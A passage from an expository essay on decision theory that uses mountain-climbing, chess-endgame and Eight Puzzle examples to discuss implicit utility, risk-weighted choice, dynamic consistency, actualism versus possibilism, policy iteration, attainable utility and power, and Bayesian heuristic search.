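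In football, as in chess, where the episode ends is partly a choice. Biro and Walker treat each drive as self-contained, and they contrast this with earlier work by Goldner, which also counted the scores expected after a drive that ended without one. Their simpler model is reliable only if the utility it assigns to losing the ball reflects what the other team can do with it. They adjust the analysis for late in the game, when a team may need a certain number of points in the time left or want to run out the clock.

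### Risk aversion that utilities cannot express

The recursion also requires options to be ranked by expected utility. This allows for some caution, since a cautious climber can give turning back a higher utility than a bold one would. But some cautious preferences can't be represented by any assignment of utilities.

The best-known case is the Allais paradox. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* presents a version by Howard Raiffa in which an urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Someone who draws an orange ball gets a fixed prize, while someone who draws a white ball can choose between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

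If the orange prize is $1 million, taking the certain million on white guarantees $1 million overall, and most people prefer that option. If the orange prize is nothing, the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people prefer the chance of $5 million. This combination of preferences violates expected utility, because the orange prize adds the same amount to both options and so cannot change which is better.

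In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends a theory that allows such preferences. Besides utilities and probabilities, it includes an attitude to risk, which determines how much better outcomes count compared with worse ones. An option's value is the utility of its worst outcome plus each further gain in utility multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. A prize of 100 with probability p, and nothing otherwise, is therefore worth r(p) × 100.

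Suppose the climber's weight is r(p) = p/(2 − p), which is below p for every probability between 0 and 1. There are two ways to value base camp:

- Folding back, r(0.7) = 0.538, so the summit attempt is worth 53.8 at high camp, still more than turning back. At base camp r(0.8) = 0.667, and 0.667 × 53.8 = 35.9.
- Valued directly, the climb is a single lottery with a 0.56 chance of 100. Since r(0.56) = 0.389, it is worth 38.9.

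Both figures are above 28, the value of going home, so she goes on whichever method she uses. If going home were worth 37, she would go home if she used folding back but continue up if she used the direct calculation.

The figures differ because multiplying the weights of two successive probabilities does not give the weight of the combined probability. It does with some other weighting functions, such as r(p) = p², which Buchak's imaginary risk-avoider, Rhoda, uses. Both methods value this climb at 31.4 for her. But if trouble below high camp brought the climber home with a utility of 50 instead of 0, Rhoda would get 49.0 by folding back and 44.6 directly. The two methods can therefore agree for an agent in one tree and disagree in another.

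### The argument from dynamic consistency

Critics object that such an agent may make a plan and then abandon it without learning anything unexpected. This happens with the weight p/(2 − p) if going home is worth 38 and turning back at high camp is worth 56. From base camp, trying for the summit is worth 38.9, going home is worth 38, and going on in order to turn back is worth 0.667 × 56 = 37.3, so she plans to try for the summit. But if she reaches high camp and looks only at what lies ahead, turning back is worth 56 and the summit attempt 53.8, so she turns back.

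What she does depends on how she treats her future choices. Lotito describes three approaches, the first two of which go back to work on changing tastes:

- A *naive* chooser sets out for the summit and turns back at high camp, so she carries out the plan she ranked last.
- A *sophisticated* chooser foresees that she will turn back, so she compares 38 with 37.3 and goes home.
- A *resolute* chooser sets out for the summit and sticks to the plan, although at high camp she would rather turn back.

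A climber who maximises expected utility never has this problem. Her 0.8 chance of reaching high camp multiplies the value of both continuations, so it cannot change which one ranks higher.

Raiffa used the urn to make the same point. Someone who announces before the draw what she will do with a white ball has no obvious reason to choose differently after drawing one, or to care what an orange ball would have paid. If she accepts both points, her ranking of the two options cannot depend on the orange prize. This is the *independence* condition behind expected utility. *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* examines how far this and similar conditions follow from principles about behaviour in decision trees.

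Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the second point. On Lotito's account, Machina disputes the assumption that an agent partway through a decision tree should treat the rest of it as a new problem. Machina regards a risk the agent has already run as "consumed" but still relevant. At high camp, the climber should therefore still include in her calculation the 20% chance of failure that she has survived, and compare 38.9 with 37.3 as she did at base camp. She then goes on as planned. Lotito treats this as substantially the same behaviour as resolute choice.

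The defence is consistent, but it makes the value of a continuation depend on the past. Suppose a second climber, with the same abilities and preferences, arrives at high camp by a safe helicopter. She has survived no risk, so she compares 56 with 53.8 and turns back, while the first climber goes on. The state must now record the dangers each has survived, much as it had to record the fuel used or the tomatoes delivered. But fuel and tomatoes affect what the agent ends up with, whereas an avalanche that never fell does not, so a separate argument is needed for counting it.

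Buchak holds that an option's worth as a means to the agent's ends depends on features of the whole option, such as its worst case and its spread. Endings have fixed utilities and complete options have fixed values, but a part of an option has no fixed value apart from the whole. In the climbing example, the summit attempt is worth 53.8 to someone who starts at high camp. Within the full plan, it counts for as much as a guaranteed 58.3 at high camp would, since 0.667 × 58.3 = 38.9. Buchak would not call this inconsistent, because she thinks that requiring the two numbers to match already assumes expected utility.

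Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, replies that such preferences can lead an agent to a *dominated* strategy, one that does worse than an available alternative in every state of the world. The sophisticated climber is open to a slightly weaker version of the charge. She would accept a summit worth only 99 if someone blocked the way back from high camp, since 0.389 × 99 = 38.5, which is more than the 38 she gets by going home. Yet she could leave the way back open and not take it. She would then get 100 instead of 99 whenever she reached the summit and do no worse when she failed. In Briggs's own example, Rhoda turns down free information and a bonus for accepting it because she foresees that the information will change her choice.

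Buchak answers that the better strategy is not available to a sophisticated chooser. At base camp, the chooser can decide only whether to set out. She cannot make the later decision for her future self, just as she could not make it for a partner. If her earlier and later selves are like two players in a game, each does the best she can given what the other will do, so neither is irrational, though the result is unfortunate for both. If she is instead a single agent who acts over time, she can resolutely adopt the whole plan and avoid the loss. Buchak doesn't decide between these views, but argues that a critic cannot assume sophisticated choice and also claim that the better plan was available all along.

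This reply is a strong answer to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't remove the practical disadvantages. A resolute climber must act against her present preference at high camp, and a sophisticated one may pay to lose an option. Briggs also complains that risk-weighting makes decisions harder to simplify, because the value of one part depends on the others. Buchak shows that this difficulty is limited. For example, suppose a dessert may be cursed and may come with a topping, and every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one. Rhoda can assess the cursed outcomes separately because they are all at the bottom of her ranking, but she can't do the same for the outcomes with a topping, because they overlap in the ranking with those without.

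Hill (2020) argues that standard treatments have formalised dynamic consistency wrongly and that a better version removes the conflict. Hill is mainly concerned with ambiguity, where the agent has no definite probabilities to use.

A climber could also accept 35.9 as her valuation. Her plans and choices would then agree, but she would care how the danger is divided into stages, since the same overall chance of success in a single stage would be worth 38.9 to her. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) reports a related difficulty in economics, which is that standard models cannot in general be consistent over time, separate attitudes to time from attitudes to risk, and allow indifference to when a risk resolves, all at once.

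Buchak also answers Richard Pettigrew's objection that valuations like Rhoda's are less accurate than expected utilities. Suppose that bets on heads and on tails each pay 100 or nothing on a fair coin, and not betting pays 50. An expected-utility maximiser values all three options at 50, while Rhoda values the bets at 25 each. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays nothing, so the squared errors total 5,000 for the maximiser and 6,250 for Rhoda. Buchak replies that decision theory needs a ranking of options, not a forecast of how each will turn out.

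The implicit utility V(s) is a forecast in this sense. A risk-averse climber who goes on twice can therefore agree that base camp has an implicit utility of 56 and still refuse to use that number to decide whether to set out.

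## How the agent's abilities and intentions change the value

Base camp is worth 56 to a climber who has a 0.7 chance of reaching the summit from high camp and intends to try. A weaker climber at the same base camp has only a 0.3 chance of reaching the summit from high camp. Everything else is the same, including the 0.8 chance of reaching high camp, the value of 28 for going home and the value of 40 for turning back.

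What the two camps are worth depends on who she is and on what she will do when she gets to high camp:

| Climber | What she will do at high camp | Value of high camp | Value of going on from base camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.7) | Try for the summit | 70 | 56 |
| Strong (0.7) | Turn back | 40 | 32 |
| Weak (0.3) | Turn back | 40 | 32 |
| Weak (0.3) | Try for the summit | 30 | 24 |

The mountain and the explicit utilities are the same for every climber, but only the weak climber who will try regardless should go home from base camp. For that climber, going on is worth 24 and going home is worth 28.

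If both climbers are going to turn back, the strong one gains nothing from her strength. Determination adds 24 to the value of going on for the strong climber and takes 8 away for the weak one. Because the effect of each trait depends on the other, it makes little sense to ask how much of the original 56 comes from skill and how much from determination.

Trying for the summit is better than turning back only if the chance of success is above 0.4, but going on with the intention of trying is better than going home whenever the chance is above 0.35. A climber of middling skill, with a chance of 0.38, should therefore go on even if she will try for the summit regardless. Going on is then worth 30.4 to her, though it would be worth 32 if she were willing to turn back instead of trying.

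### Available actions, skill and knowledge

The word "ability" covers several things that enter the calculation in different places. The Bellman equation takes its maximum over the *available actions*. *Skill* affects the probabilities of each action's outcomes. *Knowledge* limits the policies the agent can follow, because her choices cannot depend on something she doesn't know.

Suppose a storm closes the summit ridge. Every climber at high camp then has to turn back, so high camp is worth 40 to all of them. An agent who chooses well can never gain from losing an option, since she could have ignored it. But the weak climber who would have tried for the summit anyway does gain, because going on from base camp is now worth 32 to her instead of 24.

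Knowledge alone can change a state's value. Suppose a climber is equally likely to be strong or weak and cannot tell which. At high camp, trying for the summit is worth ½ × 70 + ½ × 30 = 50, and turning back is worth 40, so she tries. If she could find out before deciding, she would try when strong and turn back when weak, and high camp would be worth ½ × 70 + ½ × 40 = 55. Knowing adds 5 to the value of high camp and 4 to the value of base camp, even though her strength and the actions open to her are the same.

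In a well-known chess endgame, a player can have every action she needs and still not win. A king, bishop and knight can force checkmate against a bare king in at most 33 moves from almost any position. But the mate can be forced only in a corner of the bishop's colour, so a defender who knows this heads for a corner of the other colour. If fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, the defender can claim a draw.

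In the blog post *mating with bn stats*, Spanton (2019) counted 1,787 examples of this ending in a large commercial database and found that 368 (20.6%) were drawn. If the stronger side won all the others, it averaged about 0.90 of a point from an ending worth 1 in theory. Spanton had expected more failures and warns that the database is not a fair sample of all games played. The figure may also include a few positions where the stronger side was about to lose a piece, so it is only a rough measure of technique. Still, strong players do fail to win this ending, as Anna Ushenina, a women's world champion, did at a Grand Prix tournament in Geneva.

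The technique does not have to be perfect. Spanton had reached the ending only once in more than 3,600 games, and he was on course to mate in 36 moves from a position where 25 would have been enough. For practical purposes, the position was still worth a full point to him, because he had fifty moves in which to mate.

A novice in this ending has the same legal moves as a grandmaster and can physically make them, but she lacks the ability to win reliably because she neither knows the method nor can work it out at the board. Whether she should learn the method depends on how often she will need it. If she would draw half the time without it and always win with it, she gains a quarter of a point whenever the ending arises. At Spanton's rate of one game in 3,600, that is less than a ten-thousandth of a point per game.

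Database counts combine results from players of all strengths. Haworth and Andrist's *Model Endgame Analysis* instead calculates the value of a position for players of a given strength, using the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Its model player chooses moves at random but prefers those that leave a quicker win. The probability of choosing a move that leaves a win in d more moves is proportional to (d + 1)^(−c), where c is the player's competence. At c = 0 all moves are equally likely, and as c grows the player approaches perfection. A player with c = 20 choosing between a win in 20 more moves and a win in 21 picks the quicker one about 72% of the time.

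Small errors add up, even for a player who seems fairly competent. From the hardest positions, a perfect attacker needs 31 moves to give mate or win the rook. A player with c = 20 needs about 97 on average, according to a Markov-chain calculation like the one in the football example. Haworth and Andrist also ran 2,000 simulated games against a perfect defender, which averaged 95.6 moves and ranged from 37 to 395. The player has only a 12.67% chance of giving mate or winning the rook within fifty moves. If every other game ends in a draw, the position is worth 0.127 + ½ × 0.873 = 0.56 of a point to this player, and a full point to a perfect one. With slightly more skill, the average falls to 84 moves at c = 21 and 74 at c = 22.

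The model's player chooses each move independently of earlier ones and so has no plans, unlike a person who has studied an ending. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne played two games of this ending against Belle, a computer program with a complete table of the best moves, each time starting 31 moves from the win. *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* (Haworth, 2003) reports that Browne had to concede a draw in the first game. He then prepared exhaustively, with help from the computer's analysis of that game, and won the second exactly on move 50.

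Luck, as well as knowledge, may have contributed to the difference between Browne's two games. He made progress in the second game at points where he had stalled in the first, but the competence that Haworth and Andrist infer from his moves is about the same in both, at 19.5 and 18.4. A model player of roughly that strength would win about one such game in eight without any preparation.

### What the agent could do and what it will do

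The weak climber does not have to try for the summit. If she turned back at high camp, going on from base camp would be worth 32. When she decides whether to set out, should she base the value of going on on what she could do later or on what she will do?

Moral philosophers have debated this since the 1970s, and their standard example is about a procrastinator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the example to a 1978 paper by Holly Goldman, now Holly Smith. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made one version famous in 1986, and Chung (2019) summarises it in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the task off and nobody would review the book,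 which is the worst outcome. If he declines, the result falls somewhere in between.

Suppose his review is worth 100, someone else's is worth 50, and no review is worth 0. *Actualists* hold that he ought to decline, because accepting would in fact lead to 0. *Possibilists* hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could take, which leads to 100. The actualist compares implicit utilities under the policy the professor will actually follow, while the possibilist uses optimal values.

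The two sides disagree about which courses of action count as options when the professor decides what to do. They agree that he is able to write the review, and may even agree about the different senses in which he is able. In one sense that Goldman described, an agent can do something later if she can take a first step now, could then take a second, and so on to the end. The professor can write the review in this sense. In a stricter sense, an agent can do something later only if wanting it now would lead her to do it when the time came. The professor cannot write the review in this sense if he would put it off however sincerely he wants to write it today. Goldman came to favour the stricter sense because an agent cannot use advice to do something that no present intention would bring about.

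The main objection to possibilism is that it can require someone to take a step that will lead to the worst outcome. If the professor accepts because he ought to and then does nothing, nobody reviews the book, and the objection grows more serious as the stakes rise. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline if he is not going to write. A friend who knows his habits should obviously advise him to decline, but Fred Feldman, a possibilist, argues that the best advice may be false. Suppose a contrary child always does the opposite of what adults tell him, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right. The adults should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right.

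The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people from duties because of their own faults. The professor escapes a duty by being unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could kill nobody on either day. Because actualism counts only what he will do tomorrow, it implies that he ought to kill someone today. Actualists can answer that ignoring tomorrow's murders would be worse, but few people would want to say that he *ought* to commit today's murder.

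Possibilism can be lenient too, as a case by Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson shows. Apathetic Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, the philosopher known for arguing that the well-off should give to the poor. He could give his spare money to charity tomorrow after either evening, and the two complete courses of action would be equally good. But he will give only if he reads Singer tonight. The possibilist assigns both evenings the same optimal value because Andy could give after either one, so he may play his games even though he will then not give.

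Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they keep part of the possibilist's answer. In a passage that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) reproduces, they separate how to evaluate an option from which options to compare. They always evaluate an option by what would happen if the agent took it. The professor ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if the options are whole courses of action. It doesn't follow from the second claim that he ought to accept, so they have to give up the natural principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

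The two duties also look incompatible, since he cannot both decline and accept. Jackson and Pargetter answer, in a passage from their paper in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he would accept and not write, so he would have had no duty to decline. The answer is logically sound, but it doesn't help him much in deciding how to reply to the invitation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can object that the theory doesn't tell him which of the two duties to act on.

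Implicit utility matches the actualist's view of what accepting is worth, but it doesn't settle what the professor is obliged to do. His decision today depends heavily on whether he can do something now that will settle what he does later. If a firm resolution this morning would get the review written, then accepting with that resolution leads to 100, and he has no reason to treat his laziness as a fixed fact. If no resolution would work, counting on the review is wishful thinking. Philosophers known as securitists base their account of duty on roughly this distinction, counting only the later acts that the agent can secure now.

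### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

In the previous section's dispute over risk, naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers acted differently because of how they weighed probabilities. The same three responses arise for an agent who maximises expected utility but whose preferences change along the way. The economist Robert Strotz studied such agents in the 1950s, and in 1976 Peter Hammond studied the problem using the example of a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, but would not in fact stop. Edward McClennen developed the case for resolute choice in a 1990 book.

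One common cause is a bias towards the present. Suppose a person gives any delayed reward half its usual weight, and she can have a reward of 30 on Friday or 45 on Saturday. On Monday she compares 15 with 22.5 and plans to wait. On Friday the smaller reward is immediate and counts for the full 30, while the larger one still counts for 22.5, so she takes the smaller one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), psychological experiments suggest that such reversals are common in people and other animals.

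A change of preference on the mountain is enough to produce all three kinds of chooser. Suppose the weak climber gets summit fever. At base camp she still values turning back at 40, so her best plan is to go on to high camp and then turn back, which is worth 32. But once she is at high camp, turning back feels like a defeat and is worth only 20 to her. Trying for the summit is still worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, so she now prefers to try.

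| Chooser | At base camp | At high camp | Result, by her utilities at base camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Goes on, planning to turn back | Tries for the summit | 24 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | | 28 |
| Resolute | Goes on, planning to turn back | Turns back | 32 |

The naive climber again ends up with the plan she ranked last, while the sophisticated climber foresees the fever and compares 24 with 28. *Sophisticated present bias* describes the same contrast for people who put too much weight on the present.

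Sophisticated choice is a form of folding back, but it needs two sets of utilities. The climber uses her later utilities (30 against 20) to predict what she will do at high camp, and her present ones to judge how good that would be. If she used her present utilities for both, she would make the naive climber's mistake of predicting that she will turn back.

She can also look for ways to change what will happen. Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his companions tie him to the mast. A savings scheme that takes money straight from a person's pay and requires a month's notice to leave works in a similar way. The climber could hire a guide who will insist on turning back. A sophisticated climber will accept a fee that reduces her utility by up to 4, the difference between 32 and 28. A resolute climber doesn't need a guide. A naive climber would gain 8 from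 one but won't pay anything, since she is sure she will turn back by herself.

Few people seem to reason in the sophisticated way, at least in the laboratory. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment that used both people's decisions and how they valued the decision problems to tell the three kinds of chooser apart. Most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive ones, and very few were sophisticated. So a forecast based on the assumption that people will correctly anticipate their own later choices may well be wrong.

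Resolute choice gives the best result in the table, but critics find it puzzling that the climber should act against her preference for the sake of a plan she made in a different frame of mind. McClennen and David Gauthier answer that rationality means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, which sometimes requires keeping to a plan when another action now looks better.

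Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is an extreme test of this idea. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention, she is paid in the morning, whether or not she later drinks. By the afternoon she has no reason to drink, and if she knows this at midnight, she can hardly form the intention. Someone who reliably carries out her plans can form it and gets the million. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that, having made the plan, she is rational to drink. Many people find this conclusion absurd and take it as evidence against the two philosophers' theory.

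For Michael Bratman, whether a person should stick to a plan depends on how she will see things when the plan is finished. If the climber's summit fever will pass on the way down and she will be glad she turned back, she should keep to the plan. If she had learned something at high camp that made the summit a better prospect, sticking to the plan would be stubborn. This is a sensible test for which changes of mind to resist, though it works only if she can predict what she will regret.

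Whichever theory of rationality is right, the value of going on from base camp depends on which kind of person she actually is. If she wrongly believes she is resolute, she will choose like the naive climber and get 24.

### The circle between values and policies

To choose well, an agent has to know the values of the states it may reach. But those values depend on what it will do there, which depends on the values of the states after that. Folding back can resolve this dependence only if no state can repeat. If a state can repeat, the agent can start from a guess at the values, as Biro and Walker did. *Policy iteration*, which Ronald Howard described in 1960, starts from a guess at the policy instead.

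The agent first solves the linear equations for the value of every state under its current policy. For each state, it then picks the action that looks best given those values, which produces a new policy. It repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

Take the weak climber without summit fever, and let her start with the poor policy of going on and trying for the summit:

| Current policy | High camp | Base camp | What the values recommend |
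|---|---|---|---|
| Go on, try | 30 | 24 | Go home, turn back |
| Go home, turn back | 40 | 28 | Go on, turn back |
| Go on, turn back | 40 | 32 | No change |

After the first evaluation, she sees that turning back at high camp is worth 40 and trying only 30, so she plans to turn back there. She also decides to go home from base camp, because going on is worth only 0.8 × 30 = 24 under the policy she has just evaluated. When she evaluates the new policy, high camp is worth 40 and going on is worth 0.8 × 40 = 32, so she decides to go on from base camp after all. She needs a value for high camp to make this correction, even though she would never reach it under the new policy.

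Changing several actions at once never makes any state worse, because taking the new action once and then returning to the old policy is worth at least as much as following the old policy throughout. For the same reason, using the new action at the next step as well cannot lower the value, and so on through the rest of the episode. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies (four in this case). Each round that raises a value rules out a return to an earlier policy, so the process must stop. When it does, every action is the best one given the values, and the values satisfy the Bellman equation. This argument assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode, or that the agent discounts later rewards.

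The procedure requires the agent to be free to revise every choice. If the weak climber is going to try for the summit regardless, her action at high camp is fixed and she can revise only her choice at base camp. The procedure then stops at going home, with a value of 28. The answer is sensible in both cases, but somebody has to specify which of her future actions she can still choose and which to treat as fixed parts of her situation. Actualists and possibilists disagree over much the same question.

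Other people's policies make a state's value harder to determine. Suppose the mountain needs two climbers, and each must decide alone whether to set out from base camp or go home. If both set out, each has a prospect worth 56. If only one sets out, she ends up with 10. Going home is worth 28 whatever the other does. Each should therefore set out if she expects the other to, and go home otherwise. Both setting out and both going home are consistent with the climbers' expectations and the resulting values, so base camp can be worth either 56 or 28 to each of them, even though neither the climbers nor the mountain has changed.

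In a third answer, each goes with probability 18/46, or about 0.39. Setting out is then worth 18/46 × 56 + 28/46 × 10 = 28, the same as going home, so neither has a reason to change. Policy iteration may never settle on any of these answers. If Anna plans to go, Bea plans to stay at home, and both revise their plans at the same moment, Anna will decide to stay and Bea will decide to go. Revising again in the same way returns them to their original plans, and this cycle can repeat forever. To get a definite value, the climbers need something extra, such as a promise, a habit or a phone call.

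In games like chess, where one side gains exactly what the other loses, perfect play on both sides gives each position a single value, but the best move against a real opponent can depend on her skill. Haworth compared two rook moves available to the defender in a position from the second game between Browne and Belle. Both hold out equally long against perfect play, but one causes more trouble for attackers of low competence, and the other is significantly better against attackers with a competence above 6. In another position, one move is best against both a random player and a nearly perfect one, while a different move is better against most players in between, so the defender cannot simply order his moves by the skill of the opponents they suit. He needs an estimate of his opponent's skill. To get one, Haworth proposes starting with a range of possible competences and updating their probabilities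 after each move.

### Attainable utility and power

So far the explicit utilities have belonged to one agent with one set of aims. Researchers who want to compare situations or agents more generally often ask how well an agent *could* do from a state, given various goals. Alexander Turner calls this *attainable utility*, the optimal value of the state for a particular goal, whether or not the agent has that goal. Winning a lottery raises a person's attainable utility for most goals she might have. Putting her on the Moon without equipment lowers it for nearly all of them, including the goal of living on the Moon.

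Attainable utility, unlike implicit utility, does not depend on what the agent will actually do. For the weak climber who will try for the summit regardless, high camp has an attainable utility of 40 and an implicit utility of 30.

Turner's measure of *power* is roughly the average optimal value of a state over many possible goals. An agent has a lot of power if it could do well at most things it might want to do. A person who knows her goals today may still care about this average, because her goals may change. Power also explains why so many different plans begin with earning money or keeping options open.

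But the average depends on which goals go into it. Take the strong climber and score each goal as 1 if she achieves it and 0 otherwise:

| Goal | Base camp | High camp |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the summit | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Finish safely | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Be home tonight | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If only the summit and safety count, she has more power at high camp, where the average is 0.85, than at base camp, where it is 0.78. Adding the goal of being home tonight reverses the order, with averages of 0.57 at high camp and 0.85 at base camp. Giving the goals different weights could reverse it again. Anyone who calls one position more powerful than another should therefore say which goals they have in mind, unless the difference holds for nearly any reasonable set of goals, as it probably does for the lottery winner and the person on the Moon.

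One way to avoid averaging is to compare what agents can bring about, without scoring it. *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities* describes a proposal by Roy Fox for doing this. Each policy that an agent can feasibly carry out, given its limits on information, computation and memory, produces a probability distribution over possible courses of events. The agent's *capability space* is the set of all these distributions. For any utility function, the attainable utility is the highest expected utility that any distribution in this set gives.

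Conversely, the best attainable scores for all possible utility functions completely determine the set of distributions the agent can achieve, if the agent can mix its policies at random and the set includes its boundary. Each score rules out the distributions that would score higher on that utility function, and together the scores leave exactly the achievable set. Tests on a few goals usually give only an outer limit, because they may leave in some distributions that the agent can't achieve.

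On this approach, one agent is at least as capable as another if its set contains the other's. This comparison doesn't require choosing goals, but it leaves many pairs of agents unranked. For example, the strong climber at high camp is at least as capable as the weak one only if the strong climber can also fail on purpose. The weak climber's attempt succeeds 30% of the time and fails 70% of the time, and the strong climber cannot produce those odds by any mixture of trying sincerely and turning back. A rival who has bet on failure would therefore do better to send up the weak climber.

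Attainable utility also depends on what "feasibly" means. In the step-by-step sense of ability, a novice with a king, bishop and knight can play the winning moves, since each is legal and easy to make. If that is enough, the endgame has an attainable utility of 1 for her, just as it does for a player with perfect tables. In Goldman's stricter sense she cannot play them, because wanting to give mate would not lead her to find the moves, so her attainable utility is lower. The stricter sense describes more realistically what she can do, but it still doesn't predict what she will do. The weak climber with a guide's training and a map of the mountain may be fully able to turn back at high camp, but if she is going to try for the summit anyway, high camp is worth 30 to her.

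## Estimating the value when the search cannot reach the end

In a game like chess, nearly all the endings are too far away to search, so a program cannot fold back from them. Instead, it usually searches a limited number of moves ahead and gives each position at the limit, or *frontier*, a heuristic evaluation, which is a quick numerical estimate of its worth. It then folds these scores back as if the game ended there.

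A frontier score is an estimate of implicit utility, since the game will go on, but the calculation uses it as explicit utility. Hansson and Mayer call this taking the score at face value, and they find it both in minimax and in the decision analysts' "averaging out and folding back". This can cause trouble because a score of 0.7 for a mid-game position may be wrong, may change when the player looks further ahead, and depends on how the player will continue, whereas a win is worth 1 however long the player thinks about it.

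### Why deeper search may not help

The standard defence of the shortcut is that heuristic errors shrink as the goal gets closer, so a deeper search should have more accurate scores at its frontier. Hansson and Mayer reply that few frontier positions are closer to the goal than the starting position. For example, if only one move in three leads towards the goal and the others lead away, fewer than 8% of ten-move paths end nearer the goal than they began. A deeper search mostly adds positions whose scores are no more accurate than before, and any of them may mislead the program. Hansson and Mayer claim that this risk grows with depth even if the error never exceeds a fixed proportion of the true distance, but they leave the analysis to another paper.

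The program also picks the highest score, which tends to be too high. Suppose that a hundred frontier positions each have a true value of 50, and that the heuristic makes independent, bell-shaped errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the hundred scores then averages about 75. The highest of ten averages about 65, and the highest of a thousand about 82, so the overestimate grows with the number of frontier positions. In a two-player game, the program takes the lowest score at the opponent's turns, which biases the result downward, but the two effects need not cancel.

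The remedy is to correct each score using past experience. If the true values of such positions also vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, half the variance in the scores is error, so a position that scores 75 is worth 62.5 on average. This estimate is right no matter how many other positions scored lower, because it already allows for lucky errors.

Farquhar found a related problem in searches with optimistic scores. A position may look best because it is good or because the search has not yet examined it closely enough to find its flaws. He tried a simple remedy, a rule that switches to a new favourite only if it lies deeper in the search tree. On the larger of his test problems, this rule beat all of the more sophisticated methods when the searches were long.

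### The Bayesian Problem Solver

Hansson and Mayer's program, the Bayesian Problem Solver, corrects each score and also uses it as evidence about neighbouring positions. They tested it on the Eight Puzzle, a three-by-three frame with eight numbered tiles and a gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order.

The first step is to replace each score with a probability distribution over outcomes. The heuristic for the Eight Puzzle is the *Manhattan distance*, the total number of squares the tiles would have to move if they could pass through one another. It never exceeds the length of the shortest solution, but it is often too low. The program therefore records how often positions with a given Manhattan distance turned out to be 10 moves from the goal, 12 moves and so on.

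The distances of neighbouring places also constrain each other. If one place is 17 feet from the nearest goal, a place one foot away from it must be between 16 and 18 feet from its nearest goal. If that second place is also one foot from a third, which is 19 feet from its nearest goal, the second must be exactly 18 feet from a goal. When the distances are uncertain, the same reasoning changes the probability of each possible distance instead of giving a definite answer.

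The program combines the evidence by passing messages through the search tree. Suppose the evidence so far makes a position equally likely to be 10 or 12 moves from the goal. The program then looks at a successor, which must be one move nearer or one move further away. For simplicity, assume both are equally likely. The successor is 9 or 11 moves from the goal if the first position is 10 moves away, and 11 or 13 if the first position is 12 moves away. Suppose the successor's score occurs in 10% of positions that are 9 moves from the goal, 20% of those at 11 moves and 40% of those at 13.

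- If the first position is at distance 10, the chance of seeing this score is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.15.
- If it is at distance 12, the chance is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.30.

These two numbers are the message passed to the first position. A distance of 12 is now twice as likely as 10, so the expected distance rises from 11 to 11⅓.

For each possible outcome of a position, the program multiplies three things: the outcome's probability given the evidence elsewhere in the tree, the probability that a position with that outcome would have this score, and the messages from the successors. It then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Once the messages have gone up and down the tree, every available move has a probability distribution over outcomes, and the program chooses the move with the highest expected utility. In the Eight Puzzle, this was the move with the shortest expected distance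 to the goal.

Unlike face-value methods, this procedure still uses the scores of positions that the search has gone beyond. Hansson and Mayer trace the idea to a chess program that Alan Turing simulated by hand. The extra work grows only in proportion to the number of positions in the tree. The main weakness is that the program counts a position's evidence twice when two routes lead to it, which happens often. Hansson and Mayer suspected that this had visible effects even in small trees, but exact inference without the double counting can take impractically long.

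### The Eight Puzzle test

Hansson and Mayer compared their program with Minimin, a one-player version of the usual shortcut. Minimin searches every line to a fixed depth, makes one move towards the frontier position with the lowest score, and then searches again. They measured how often each program's move led closer to the goal.

The Bayesian Problem Solver chose the correct move more than 70% of the time with fewer than seven levels of search, or about 175 positions. Minimin needed 25 levels, or about 6 million positions, to reach 70%. The first version of the Bayesian program learned its probabilities from every position in the puzzle, which would be impossible in a harder problem. When Hansson and Mayer instead trained it on 1,000 random positions and the 500 nearest the goal, it had to search about 750 positions to reach 70%.

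The ratio between 175 and 6 million is not a good measure of how much work the Bayesian method saves, because the two 70% figures come from different sets of positions. At each search depth, Hansson and Mayer left out starting positions that were closer to the goal than the search was deep. At 25 levels, this leaves only positions at least 25 moves away, from which nearly 69% of random moves are correct. They therefore call the comparison generous to Minimin, which at that depth was only about one percentage point better than chance.

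Farquhar gives a more useful comparison, using results that Mayer published in 1994. It measures how many moves a choice adds on average if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. The Bayesian program got this average down to 0.5 moves with about 90 positions, while Minimin needed about 2,000, still more than twenty times as many.

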